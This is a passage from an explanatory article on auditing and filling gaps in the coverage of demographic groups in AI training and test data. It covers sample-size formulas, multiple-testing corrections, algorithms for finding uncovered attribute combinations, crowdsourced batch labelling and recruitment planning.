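Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total across all groups. The first term is error that only the group's own examples can reduce. The second term shrinks as data from any group is added, because much of what a program learns about one group also applies to others. The last term is error that remains no matter how much data is added. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments, and they can differ between groups.

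Rolf and colleagues split each of five datasets into two groups, trained models on many mixtures of the two, and fitted the formula to the results. The exponent p determines how fast the first term shrinks as a group's examples increase. The table uses their estimates of p to show how much that term falls when the number of examples grows tenfold.

| Task | Group | Fall in the group's own term |
|---|---|---|
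| Air or land (photographs) | Animals | 66% |
| | Vehicles | 71% |
| Malignant skin lesion (photographs) | Aged 55 or over | 37% |
| | Under 55 | 26% |
| Book rating (review text) | History | 16% |
| | Fantasy | 5% |
| Passing an online course (records) | Less education | 28% |
| | More education | 14% |
| Income over $50,000 (census records) | Women | 4% |
| | Men | 38% |

Adding examples of a group helped most with photographs. For the animals and vehicles, almost all the improvement came from the group's own images, and the fit gives no value to the other group's images. For the skin lesions, images of younger patients did almost nothing for patients aged 55 or over, while a larger total helped the younger group. For the text and records, the total number of examples generally mattered more than the number from the group itself.

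The fits are imprecise, and Rolf and colleagues warn against treating them as recipes. In one experiment, they fitted the formula to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews and used it to choose the best mixture for a new set of 40,000. Across ten pilot samples, the recommended share for history books ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

A more important limit for thin coverage is that the fits begin at a minimum group size. That minimum ranges from 50 examples for the records to 2,500 for the book reviews, and is 500 for the animals and vehicles. The fits therefore provide little evidence about a group of 22, such as FairFace's Middle Eastern women over 70. The groups were also defined by one attribute at a time, and Rolf and colleagues leave combined groups to later work.

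Under this formula, if all groups are equally hard to learn and the goal is the lowest average error across the whole population, each group's share of the training data should be proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p + 1). With p = 0.5, close to the estimates for animals and vehicles, a group that is 10% of the population should be about 19% of the training data. The first examples of a group reduce its error the most, so adding examples of a small group lowers the average error more than adding examples of a large one, up to a point well short of equal numbers.

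### Groups that gain little from more of their own data

Other experiments contradict the idea that more examples of a group always help. In the study that introduced frequency coverage to AI training data, Lanus and colleagues measured how uneven combinations of attributes affect performance, using one public dataset and several standard learning algorithms. As the data became more skewed, performance sometimes fell and sometimes rose. Methods that rank how much a model relies on each attribute did not predict where the skew would matter, and adding more data did not necessarily remove its effects. They call this a pilot study, and one dataset is too few to show how common each outcome is.

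Extra data can even do harm. Rolf and colleagues worked with 16,965 images of skin lesions from several medical studies, one of which supplied 7,401 images, all benign. When the program was trained without that study, its chance of ranking a malignant lesion above a benign one in images from the other studies rose from 89.0% to 90.5%. The extra images differed too much from the ones the program had to judge.

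Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They took models already trained on chest X-rays, skin lesions or online comments and trained them further on eleven datasets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the second round of training included any. For skin lesions, accuracy on images from one source was almost ten points lower when the second round included none of them.

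A group might benefit from more data because it was rare in the original training set, because the model did badly on it, or because its members had an unusual mixture of correct answers. None of these common explanations consistently predicted which groups would benefit. The distance between the two groups in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers into which it converts each example, was a better predictor. This distance ranges from 0, when the groups' representations are indistinguishable, to 1, when they don't overlap.

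A model trained to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones did not need colour, and its representations of red and green digits overlapped. Its accuracy on red digits hardly depended on how many were in the training data. But it had to recognise each digit, and its accuracy on digits below 5 dropped sharply when they became rare in training.

Alloula and colleagues also proved a limit for models in which only the last step changes. If two groups are at most ε apart among examples with the same correct answer, changing the groups' shares can change accuracy on either group by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. Training a model to bring the groups closer together also made it less sensitive to their shares, though both effects were small.

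The practical test used two large models for reading X-rays. Balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing it by the angle of the X-ray or the type of procedure raised average accuracy for the groups by about three points. A dataset builder might therefore gain more from balancing visual attributes than demographic ones, which fits Wu and Bowyer's argument for recording lighting and head pose. But the evidence comes from medical images and comments, always with two groups and a yes-or-no question, and may not carry over to face recognition, which has to separate individuals within a group. Alloula and colleagues also warn that people could misuse their findings as an excuse not to collect data on marginalised groups.

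### How many test images a group needs

Extra training data may or may not help a group, but test data is always necessary to find out. If a program's true error rate on a group is e, and the auditor wants an estimate that is within a margin m of it 95% of the time, the number of images needed is about

n = 1.96² × e(1 − e) / m²

If a group's error rate is 10%, estimating it to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138 images. Halving the margin quadruples the number.

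Telling two groups apart takes more, because both rates are uncertain. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, use a standard formula for the number of images per group:

n = ½ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (arcsin √e₁ − arcsin √e₂))²

The two error rates are e₁ and e₂. Setting z₁ = 1.96 gives the test a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal, and setting z₂ = 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For error rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 424 examples per group, and other textbook formulas give about 430. The next table shows such figures multiplied by the 72 cells of the five-attribute portrait example.

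| What the auditor wants to know | Images per group | Images for 72 cells |
|---|---|---|
| An error rate near 10%, to within 5 points | 138 | 9,900 |
| An error rate near 10%, to within 2 points | 864 | 62,200 |
| Whether two rates are 5% and 10% or equal | 424 | 30,500 |
| Whether two rates are 20% and 25% or equal | 1,090 | 78,600 |
| Whether two rates are 1% and 2% or equal | 2,250 | 162,300 |

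These totals assume that the collector fills every cell exactly. With random sampling, it would take about 138,000 images to get 138 from a cell that makes up one in a thousand of the population.

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues use the formula to measure bias, treating a program as more biased the fewer images it takes to detect a gap. They applied this measure to published results for five face recognition programs, requiring a 90% chance of detection. One program recognised 65% of Asian women and 80% of Asian men, a gap that would take 154 images per group to detect. Another recognised 96.0% of Indian women and 96.1% of Indian men, a gap that would take more than half a million.

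A program that makes no errors on a small group's test images may also still have a high error rate. A program with a true error rate of 9.5% has a 5% chance of making no errors on 30 images, so a perfect score on 30 images rules out only error rates above about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. With nine images, the median for the combined groups in FHIBE, a perfect score is compatible with an error rate of 28%. As a rough guide, making no errors on n images rules out error rates above 3/n, so ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 images.

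The rule of 30 examples per group gives too few to estimate an error rate. With 30 images and a true error rate of 10%, the margin of error is about eleven points either way. A minimum of 30 or 50 is reasonable for checking that a dataset has not overlooked a group, but estimating a program's error rate on that group takes hundreds of examples.

All these figures also assume one image per person. Several pictures of the same face tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than pictures of different people. The National Physical Laboratory ran 3,914 searches for its false-match test, almost ten per volunteer, including about 590 for the 60 Black women. If those searches had been independent, the standard error of the women's 9.9% rate would have been about 1.2 points. The laboratory's figure is 2.6 points, equivalent to about 130 independent searches. Adding volunteers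 would have improved the estimate far more than taking ten more photographs of each existing one.

An auditor who can't collect enough images for 72 groups can report fewer groups. Measuring error rates for the six combinations of skin tone and gender takes about 830 images (138 each) instead of 9,900, but these rates will hide any problem confined to one age band or to dim light.

### Testing many groups at once

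Even when every cell has enough images, testing many cells can produce false alarms. A test at the usual 5% level flags a difference one time in twenty when there is none. An auditor who compares each of 72 cells with the rest of the data will therefore get, on average, 72 × 0.05 = 3.6 false alarms from a program that treats everyone alike. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 97.5%.

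The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 72 tests, a difference counts only if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 0.07% of the time. This keeps the risk of even one false alarm below 5%, but each group then needs about 2.3 times as many images for the same chance of detecting a real gap.

The police test shows what is at stake. The laboratory made twelve main comparisons, six for false matches and six for missed ones, and found five significant differences. It noted that many tests increase the risk of false alarms and that stricter methods can hide real differences, but decided that it did not need those methods. With twelve tests one would expect 0.6 false alarms on average. Bonferroni's rule lowers the limit from 0.05 to 0.0042, and two of the five differences no longer pass. They are the one between women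 and men in false matches, with a p-value of 0.025, and the one between age groups, with a p-value of 0.005. (The p-value is the probability of so large a difference arising by chance.)

Sture Holm's less strict method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first one that is not below its threshold. It gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni's rule, but the age difference remains significant because its p-value, the fourth smallest, is below 0.05/9, or 0.0056. The difference between Black women and Black men has a p-value below 0.001 and is significant under either method. The overall difference between women and men is not significant under either, so the finding for the combined group is more secure than the finding for gender alone.

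Auditors who mainly want a list of groups to investigate can use a looser standard, the false discovery rate, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups instead of trying to prevent every one. Another option is to retest only the flagged groups. If 72 tests flag four groups by accident, repeating those four tests on new images will produce only 0.2 false alarms on average. The retest needs new images of only four groups, far fewer than it would take to more than double the images in all 72.

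### Borrowing data from larger groups

When a group is too small to judge on its own data, statisticians often combine its figures with those of other groups. One way is to add imaginary examples that follow the overall error rate, which changes the estimate for a small group much more than for a large one. Suppose the overall error rate is 6% and a program gets three of a group's nine images wrong, a raw error rate of 33%. Adding 20 imaginary images with 1.2 errors lowers the estimate to 4.2/29, or 14%. For a group with 300 errors in 900 images, the same 20 images lower the estimate only from 33.3% to 32.7%.

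This keeps a few unlucky images from making a small group's results look terrible, but it also makes a small group that the program really does serve badly look almost normal. The choice of 20 was also arbitrary. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) notes a similar difficulty with a published fairness measure that smooths small groups in this way. With many attributes, most groups have so few members that the result depends mainly on the smoothing.

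A more refined method estimates the rate for each combined group from the rates for larger groups that share its attributes. It might predict the rate for Black women from the rates for Black people and for women. This method can be checked against the police figures. The prediction below is the false-match rate for the ethnic group multiplied by the rate for the gender, divided by the overall rate of 2.7%.

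| Group | Predicted (%) | Measured (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 7.7 | 9.9 |
| Black men | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Asian women | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| Asian men | 2.2 | 5.3 |

The prediction is about eight times too high for Black men, and it reverses the measured gap between Asian women and men, though that gap could be due to chance. Statisticians can reduce these errors by adjusting each group's estimate toward its own data, but the smallest groups have little data to adjust with. Pooling works when combined groups behave as their separate attributes suggest, but researchers study combined groups because they may not.

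### Groups too small to judge

Below some size, the uncertainty about a group's error rate is larger than any gap the auditor hopes to measure. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) calls this size the resolution limit. It argues that most methods for making programs fairer don't account for the limit, so they reduce accuracy by "correcting" differences that are only noise.

The paper proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance can't explain. For each group, the auditor calculates the gap between its results and everyone else's, with an uncertainty range. If the range includes zero, the group scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the range. For example, if a program wrongly rejects members of a small group at a rate 20 percentage points higher than everyone else, with a range from −5 to 45, the group scores zero. A large group with an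 8-point gap and a range from 5 to 11 scores 5. The overall figure is the average score across all groups.

The paper's training method, SAFER, applies the same idea by penalizing gaps between groups, with a smaller penalty for gaps that could be noise. In tests on three standard datasets and some purpose-built variants, it gave a better trade-off between fairness and predictive performance than earlier methods when groups were small. When there were no reliable gaps to correct, it left performance almost unchanged.

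This is a sensible way to avoid false corrections. As an audit score, though, it has the same weakness as Himmelreich and colleagues' lenient test, because a company that collects fewer images of a group tends to look fairer. Averaging adds to the problem. If one of 72 groups has an excess of 20 points, known with certainty, and the rest have none, the overall figure is under 0.3 points.

Instead of testing every group, Němeček and colleagues use optimisation to find the one with the largest difference between its share of the people a program accepts and its share of the people it rejects. If darker-skinned women are 2% of those accepted and 9% of those rejected, the difference is seven points. The data needed for a reliable answer grows in proportion to the number of attributes, whereas for most measures that compare whole populations it grows exponentially. However, groups that are rare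 among both the accepted and the rejected can barely affect the score, as also happens when auditors multiply each group's gap by its share of the data. Němeček and colleagues concede that neglecting small groups is a failing of this technical approach, but see merit in checking every group that the data allows.

An auditor can partly make up for this by listing the groups that were too small to judge, with their counts, beside the results for the others. Readers then won't assume that the small groups passed.

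## Finding the groups that fall below the minimum

Once an auditor has chosen a minimum count, they can count every group and mark those with too few examples. With more than a handful of attributes, this produces a very long list, and most of its entries follow from others. For example, a dataset with no portraits in dim light also has no women, turned heads or older women in dim light. Asudeh and colleagues devoted most of their 2018 paper to this problem. Their method lists only the gaps that do not follow from gaps in broader groups, and it tries to find them without counting every group.

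### Patterns, parents and children

A pattern describes a group by a row of symbols, one for each attribute. Each symbol is either a value or an X, which means any value. In the portrait example with five attributes, the symbols stand, in order, for skin tone, age, lighting, head pose and gender. The pattern 2XXX1 means darker-skinned women of any age, in any lighting and any pose, and 22XX1 means darker-skinned women aged 60 or over. The level of a pattern is the number of attributes it fixes, so these two have levels 2 and 3.

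Each attribute in a pattern can take any of its values or an X, so the number of patterns is the product of (number of values + 1) over all the attributes. The portraits have 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 432 patterns. These are XXXXX, which matches everyone, and the 12 single values, 57 pairs, 134 triples, 156 four-way combinations and 72 cells counted earlier.

Replacing one fixed value in a pattern with an X gives a parent of that pattern, and replacing one X with a value gives a child. The parents of 22XX1 are X2XX1 (women of 60 or over), 2XXX1 (darker-skinned women) and 22XXX (darker-skinned people of 60 or over). Every portrait that matches a pattern also matches all its parents, so a pattern cannot have more examples than any of its parents. If the dataset has only 20 darker-skinned women, it cannot have 30 darker-skinned women in dim light. If a pattern falls below the minimum count τ, all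 its children and their children do too.

A group can fall below the minimum even when all its parents meet it. For example, all three parents of 22XX1 can have hundreds of examples while 22XX1 has none, and an auditor needs to know about these cases. Asudeh and colleagues call a pattern a maximal uncovered pattern if it has fewer than τ examples and each of its parents has at least τ. Researchers in data mining call nearly the same thing a minimal infrequent itemset. The names differ because "maximal" refers to how broad the group is and "minimal" to how few attributes it takes to describe it.

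### Small examples

The paper gives an example with five records and three yes/no attributes. If the attributes are lighting, head pose and gender, the records 010, 001, 000, 011 and 001 describe two men and three women, some turned and some facing the camera, all in bright light. Each position in a pattern can be 0, 1 or X (either value), so there are 27 patterns. With a minimum of one record per pattern, nine are uncovered: 1XX, 1X0, 1X1, 10X, 11X, 100, 101, 110 and 111. Only 1XX, "dim light", is maximal, because the other eight are narrower cases of it.

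The nine portrait types that together contain every pair of values are a harder case. Suppose the company takes 30 portraits of each type, 270 in all, and sets the minimum at 30. The table shows how many patterns fall below that minimum.

| Attributes fixed | Patterns | Uncovered | Maximal uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 134 | 51 | 51 |
| 4 | 156 | 111 | 2 |
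| 5 | 72 | 63 | 0 |
| All | 432 | 225 | 53 |

Every pair meets the minimum, so all 51 missing triples, including darker-skinned women of 60 or over, are maximal uncovered patterns. Two four-way combinations are also maximal: 2X000 (darker-skinned men facing the camera in bright light) and X2000 (men of 60 or over facing the camera in bright light). Both are missing although every triple inside them is present, so an auditor who stopped at triples would overlook them.

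Asudeh and colleagues summarise such a result with the maximum covered level, the largest number λ such that every maximal uncovered pattern fixes more than λ attributes. They ignore patterns that an expert has judged impossible or irrelevant. The maximum covered level is 2 for the portraits and 0 for the five records, because one attribute value is missing from them.

The measure is sensitive to the minimum. Raising the company's minimum from 30 examples to 31 would make 30 of the 57 pairs fail, because each of them appears in only one of the nine types. The maximum covered level would then drop to 1. An auditor should therefore check the counts near the minimum as well as the list of groups below it.

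### Three ways to search

The plain method counts the examples that match each pattern, then compares the uncovered patterns in pairs and discards those that follow from others. It did not finish within the time limit in any of Asudeh and colleagues' experiments. Their three alternatives use the rule that a child pattern never has more examples than its parents.

Pattern-Breaker starts with the most general pattern, XXX, and moves down one level at a time to more specific ones. If a pattern has enough examples, the search generates its children. Otherwise, it records the pattern as a maximal uncovered pattern and goes no further down. Most patterns have several parents, so to avoid generating the same pattern more than once, the search fills in only the Xs to the right of the last fixed value. For example, it generates 0X1 from 0XX but not from XX1. Before counting the examples for a new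 pattern, the search checks whether any of its other parents is uncovered, in which case the pattern cannot be maximal.

On the five records, Pattern-Breaker counts the matching records for 19 patterns, the 18 that have enough examples and 1XX, and never generates the other eight. It has to pass through all the covered patterns to reach the uncovered ones, so it is slow when the dataset is mostly well covered and the gaps involve many attributes.

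Pattern-Combiner works from specific patterns to general ones. It reads the records once to count the cells, then gets every other count by addition. For example, the number of bright portraits of women is the number facing the camera plus the number turned. The algorithm keeps only uncovered patterns and combines them into more general ones. An uncovered pattern is maximal if all its parents have enough examples. On the five records, it counts the eight cells, finds four empty, and combines those into 10X, 11X, 1X0 and 1X1, then into 1XX, so it counts 13 patterns in all.

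This method is slow when most patterns are uncovered, because it must work through all of them. It is also slow when attributes have many values. Asudeh and colleagues tried it on a catalogue of 116,300 diamonds with seven attributes of three to ten values each. The method therefore starts from 100,800 cells, compared with 128 for seven yes/no attributes, and Pattern-Combiner was always the slowest of the three.

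If most of the gaps lie in the middle levels, both methods have to cross about half of the patterns. DeepDiver, which is meant for this case, goes straight down until it meets an uncovered pattern, then climbs through uncovered parents until it reaches a pattern whose parents all have enough examples. In the five-record example, it might go from XXX to X0X to 10X, which has no examples. It would then climb to 1XX, a parent of 10X that also has none. The only parent of 1XX is XXX, which has five examples, so 1XX is maximal.

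Once the search finds a maximal uncovered pattern, it doesn't need to count any pattern more specific or more general than it. The more specific ones must be uncovered and cannot be maximal, and the more general ones must have enough examples. This saves no work on the five records, because nearly all the remaining patterns are covered and unrelated to 1XX, but it helps in larger datasets with many gaps.

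Asudeh and colleagues compared the methods on a million Airbnb listings with 15 yes/no attributes, such as whether the property has a washer, which give about 14 million patterns. They raised the minimum from one listing to 10,000. As the minimum rose and the gaps became more general, Pattern-Breaker got faster and Pattern-Combiner got slower, and the two were about equal at a minimum of 100. DeepDiver was about as fast as the better of the two, or faster, throughout, so it is the sensible default for an auditor who does not know where the gaps are.

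All three methods took less than 100 seconds on 10,000 to a million listings. The number of records had little effect on the running time, partly because of how the program counts. It first merges identical records, so the five records become four combinations (000, 001, 010 and 011) with counts of 1, 2, 1 and 1. For each attribute value, it stores a row of bits marking the combinations that have it. To count 0X1, it takes the bits for a first digit of 0 (1111) and a last digit of 1 (0101), keeps the positions where both are 1, and adds the counts there, which gives 2 + 1 = 3.

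Shortcuts in the search can cause errors. In *IntersectionRE*, Layegh, Payberah and Matskin looked for gaps in text data used to train programs that extract facts such as who founded a company. Their version of DeepDiver checks only the parent that led to each pattern and leaves the full check until the end. In their example, the minimum is 30% of the records. Latino men make up 20% and men 80%, so the search flags Latino men as a possible maximal pattern. But Latino women make up only 5%, so Latino people make up 25% and also fall short. The maximal pattern is therefore "Latino, any gender", which is not in the paper's search tree. The final check corrects this only if it counts that group as well.

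A minimum expressed as a share can also be impossible to meet. For example, six combinations of gender and ancestry cannot each make up 30% of a dataset, however much data anyone collects.

### Why no method is always fast

Asudeh and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee to list all maximal uncovered patterns in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the data. For the proof, they constructed a dataset for which the list itself is enormous. It has n records and n yes/no attributes, where n is even. Record i has a 1 for attribute i and a 0 for every other attribute, and the minimum is n/2 + 1 records.

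With n = 4, the records are 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001, and the minimum is 3. The four patterns with a single 1, such as 1XXX, each match one record, so they are uncovered. The patterns with a single 0 each match three records, so they are covered. The six patterns with two 0s, such as 00XX, each match two records, so they are uncovered even though both their parents are covered. The list therefore has ten entries.

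In general, the list contains the n patterns with a single 1 and all the patterns with exactly n/2 zeros. Writing C(n, n/2) for the number of ways to choose half of the n attributes, its length is

n + C(n, n/2)

The paper states that this is more than 2ⁿ, which is wrong. The two are equal for n = 2, and for larger n the sum is smaller, for example 10 against 16 when n = 4. The conclusion survives, however. The numbers of ways to choose 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n attributes add up to 2ⁿ. There are n + 1 of these numbers and C(n, n/2) is the largest, so it must be at least their average:

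C(n, n/2) ≥ 2ⁿ / (n + 1)

The list therefore still grows exponentially. With 40 records and 40 attributes, it has about 138 billion entries, and just printing it would take too long.

This result applies to the worst case, and its proof uses an artificial dataset. If the list is short, better methods are possible in theory. One method finds the patterns one after another, and the time to find the next grows only slightly faster than a fixed power of the size of the data and of the list so far.

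Auditors can limit the search to patterns that fix only a few attributes. With 35 yes/no attributes there are about 50 quadrillion patterns, but only 2,451 of them fix two attributes or fewer. DeepDiver found all the gaps among those 2,451 patterns in a million Airbnb listings in about ten seconds. The limited search misses any group that falls short only when three or more attributes are combined, including all 53 maximal patterns in the portrait example.

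### What the searches found in real data

Asudeh and colleagues also searched the COMPAS records from their training experiment. The same four attributes, sex (two values), age band (four), race (four) and marital status (seven), give 600 patterns. They set the minimum at only ten records. Every value of each attribute met it, so an audit of one attribute at a time would have found no problem. The search found 65 maximal uncovered patterns, of which 19 fix two attributes, 23 fix three and 23 fix all four.

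The 19 pairs are the most serious because they are the widest groups, and they make up nearly a fifth of the 102 possible pairs. One is XX23, widowed Hispanic people, of whom the dataset has two. This entry replaces 14 narrower ones, such as widowed Hispanic women and widowed Hispanic men over 60.

Both of the widowed Hispanic people in the data had offended repeatedly. A program trained on the records might generalize from them and rate every widowed Hispanic person as likely to reoffend. Asudeh and colleagues think the program would more likely ignore two examples and apply what it learned from other people, which could cause different errors. The count shows only that the data contains almost no evidence about this group, not which of these would happen.

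Some of the 65 gaps matter less than others, such as those where marital status is "unknown" or where people under 20 are widowed or divorced, which is rare. Asudeh and colleagues recommend that an expert review the list, and they write rules that exclude such combinations before anyone plans further collection. One of their rules treats everyone under 20 as single. That goes too far, because a few teenagers are married, and an audit that excludes them cannot show how few there are.

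In the Airbnb data, a search over 1,000 listings with 13 yes/no attributes and a minimum of 50 found several thousand maximal uncovered patterns. Only one fixes a single attribute, fewer than forty fix two, and most fix five or six.

The middle levels dominate because 1,000 listings are too few to cover them. Five yes/no attributes have 32 combinations, so giving each one 50 examples would take 1,600 listings. With 1,000, at most 20 combinations can pass for each of the 1,287 ways to choose five of the 13 attributes. Most of the list therefore reflects the size of the dataset, and would be much the same if the attributes had been assigned at random. The single value and the pairs on the list are more informative, because 1,000 listings would be enough to cover them. An auditor can check whether a dataset is large enough before searching. To cover every combination of λ attributes, it needs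 at least τ examples for each combination in the set of λ attributes that has the most combinations.

### Broad categories and continuous values

Replacing a value with an X is sometimes too big a step. If a dataset has few Hmong women over 60, the auditor would want to know whether it has enough Asian women over 60 before looking at all women over 60. *On Finding Minimal Infrequent Elements in Multi-dimensional Data* (Elbassioni, 2014) extends the idea to attributes whose values form a hierarchy, so that each step up to a broader category gives a more general pattern. In one example, from a shop with a minimum of two sales, only one customer bought a jacket with hiking boots. Nobody bought a jacket with any other footwear, so the list should include "jacket with any footwear" rather than "jacket with hiking boots". Builders who record fine categories can therefore search at every level of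 detail at once.

Dividing a continuous quantity such as age into bands can put people of 35 and 36 in different groups. In *Coverage-based Data-centric Approaches for Responsible and Trustworthy AI*, Shahbazi, Erfanian and Asudeh describe an alternative that uses distance. A combination of values counts as covered if the dataset has at least k records within a chosen distance of it. With two attributes, the auditor can map the uncovered region exactly. With more, the exact calculation becomes impractical, so their method estimates the region by testing random points. Choosing a distance is no less arbitrary than choosing bands when the attributes have different units, as age and brightness do.

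### The same search in privacy research

Statistical offices have long looked for rare combinations too, because these can identify people. Demchuk and Leith (2014), in *A Fast Minimal Infrequent Itemset Mining Algorithm*, use search logs that the internet company AOL published in 2006 with users' names replaced by numbers. They took the logs of the first 65,517 users and merged rare search terms, and separately rare web pages, so that every term and every page appeared at least five times. Yet 586,698 pairs of a term and a page still appeared only once. Balancing a dataset one attribute at a time fails for the same reason, since common values can still form rare combinations.

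Only some of these tools suit a coverage audit. SUDA2, a program used by the British and Australian statistical offices, finds combinations that occur exactly once. It ignores combinations that are absent from the data, since an absent person cannot be identified, but those are the most important ones for an audit.

Demchuk and Leith's program was up to almost a hundred times faster than earlier ones but used much more memory. The overlap between the two fields also reveals a privacy risk, since a published list of uncovered groups with counts of one or two can point to particular people.

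### Pictures without labels

All these searches need a table of attributes, which many image collections lack. Paying people to label every picture is expensive, and classifiers make too many mistakes on rare groups. *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets* (Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh, 2023) describes a way to check a group's count without labelling every picture, using paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs.

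It is easy to confirm that a common group reaches the minimum. If the minimum is 50 women, for example, workers can stop once they have found 50. But to show that a collection has fewer than 50, workers who look at pictures one at a time have to check almost all of them.

Mousavi and colleagues therefore ask about batches. A worker sees up to 50 pictures and answers whether at least one shows a woman. If the answer is no, the program asks nothing more about that batch. If it is yes, the program splits the batch in half and asks about the halves. When the first half contains no women, the second must contain at least one, so the program skips that question. Non-overlapping batches with a yes answer each contain at least one woman, so the number of such batches is a minimum for the number of women. The program stops when this number reaches τ. If it runs out of batches first, the group is uncovered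 and the program has its exact count.

In the paper's small example there are 16 pictures and τ is 3. Workers say yes to the whole set and to both halves, so there are at least two members of the group. They say no to the first and third quarters, so the second and fourth must each contain at least one member, and there is no need to ask about them. Workers then say yes to both halves of the second quarter, which brings the count to three after seven questions.

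The live test used 1,522 portraits, including 215 of women, with τ = 50. Three workers answered each question, and the majority decided. Mousavi and colleagues ran the test three times with different ways of screening workers, and compared the method with asking about one picture at a time.

| Screening | Questions, in batches | Questions, one by one |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 74 | 342 |
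| Majority vote and a qualification test | 75 | 386 |
| Majority vote and a good record on the site | 71 | 284 |

Of the 660 answers in the batch runs, 1.36% were wrong, and none of the errors changed a result. Workers received 10 cents per answer in the first run and 5 cents in the others, for a total of $44.10. Amazon charged another $8.82.

Asking about portraits in batches took fewer questions but showed workers more pictures. The first round included all 1,522 portraits, and the 40 or so further questions showed about 25 each, for a total of some 2,500 pictures, compared with about 340 when asking about them one by one. A worker could, however, stop looking at a batch after finding the first woman. Part of the buyer's saving came from paying the same for a harder question.

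Batches help most when a group is scarce. In a collection of 3,000 faces with 20 women, the method took 221 questions, while checking pictures one at a time would have taken close to 3,000. With 200 women, it took 51. In simulations with 100,000 images, the hardest case was a group whose size was almost exactly the minimum, because the program then has to separate nearly every member from the others.

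The number of questions is at most roughly N/n + τ log n, where N is the number of images and n the size of the first batches. Mousavi and colleagues give this limit as 115 for their live test, which uses base-10 logarithms, but halving a batch calls for base 2, which gives about 312. The 221 questions for the 20 women exceed the roughly 145 that the base-10 formula would allow, which confirms the error. Those 221 questions are also 7.4% of the 3,000 images, above the paper's simulated worst case of 6%. Neither slip changes the practical result, but an auditor with a small collection should plan for more than 6%.

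For large collections, the first term dominates. Showing each of 100,000 pictures once, 50 at a time, takes 2,000 questions. If three workers answer each question at 5 cents per answer, the total is $300 before fees.

A classifier can reduce the number of questions further if its labels are good. The program takes the pictures that the classifier labelled as women and asks workers whether any of them shows someone who is not a woman. On one set of portraits, using the face-analysis software DeepFace cut the number of questions from 80 to between 14 and 17. On the collection with 20 women, DeepFace's overall accuracy was above 96%, but only 8% to 10% of the faces it labelled as women were women. Workers therefore had to check its labels one by one, and the total fell only from 221 to between 134 and 143. With 200 women among the 3,000, using DeepFace increased the number of questions from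 51 to 89 or 97, depending on the version.

To check combined groups, the program could search for each one separately, but the work would multiply with the number of groups. Mousavi and colleagues instead start by having workers label 100 random pictures one at a time. They then combine the groups that look rare in this sample into one question, such as whether a batch shows anyone who is Native American, Asian or Middle Eastern. If these groups together fall below the minimum, each one does too, so one search is enough for all of them.

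Adding the counts for cells then gives the counts for wider groups, as in Pattern-Combiner. With a minimum of 50, a collection with 15 Asian women and 20 Asian men has too few Asian people, while one with 28 and 32 has enough, and workers don't need to answer any more questions to establish this. But merging groups into one search can add work. If three groups are each below the minimum but together above it, the merged search doesn't show whether any one of them is below it, so the workers have to start again with each group separately.

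## Filling the gaps

The surest remedy is to find and photograph more people from the groups that fall below the minimum, but this is also the slowest and usually the most expensive. Dataset builders can instead take examples from other datasets, give their existing examples more weight, use what similar groups have in common, or generate artificial examples. Each of these shortcuts relies on an assumption about the missing people, and the smaller the group, the harder that assumption is to check.

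### Choosing whom to photograph

Recruiting separately for every gap wastes money, because one person can fill several. Suppose the company's search finds six pairs of values with too few portraits:

- darker-skinned women
- darker-skinned people aged 60 or over
- people aged 60 or over in dim light
- people with turned heads in dim light
- lighter-skinned people with turned heads
- people under 30 with turned heads

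Asudeh and colleagues use a greedy method, which picks the type of portrait that fills the most gaps, then repeats this with the remaining gaps. The first pick is a darker-skinned woman of 60 or over, in dim light, with her head turned. Her portrait fills the first four gaps, more than any other type. A lighter-skinned person under 30 with a turned head fills the other two. If each group is 20 portraits short, the company needs 40 new portraits instead of the 120 needed to fill each gap separately. The second type can be of any gender and in any lighting, and the program reports it that way so that collectors have more people to choose from.

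The auditor also has to decide how many attributes to cover in combination. In the earlier example of five records, all in bright light, the only maximal gap was "dim light". If the minimum is one record, one portrait of anybody in dim light closes it. But if every pair of values must occur, the dataset also lacks men, women, turned heads and forward-facing heads in dim light. Two portraits supply all four pairs, for example a man facing the camera and a woman with her head turned. Covering every combination of all three attributes would take four portraits. The program therefore has to work from all the gaps at the chosen level, because filling only the maximal ones would add too few portraits.

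The greedy method can miss the shortest list. Suppose the gaps are women in dim light, lighter-skinned women, darker-skinned people with turned heads, and darker-skinned men. Two types of portrait can fill them all: lighter-skinned women in dim light, and darker-skinned men with turned heads. But a darker-skinned woman in dim light with her head turned also fills two gaps, so the method may pick her first. The remaining gaps, lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men, can't be filled by the same person, so the list needs three types. When the gaps are pairs and each portrait shows ten pairs, the greedy list is never more than 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9, times as long as the shortest.

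Finding a list that is certain to be the shortest is much harder. Two gaps can share a person unless they need different values of the same attribute, so the task is to sort the gaps into as few groups as possible without putting two clashing gaps together. A school faces the same problem when it schedules exams in as few sessions as possible without giving any pupil two at once. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that a method that solved every case quickly would also solve thousands of other difficult problems quickly.

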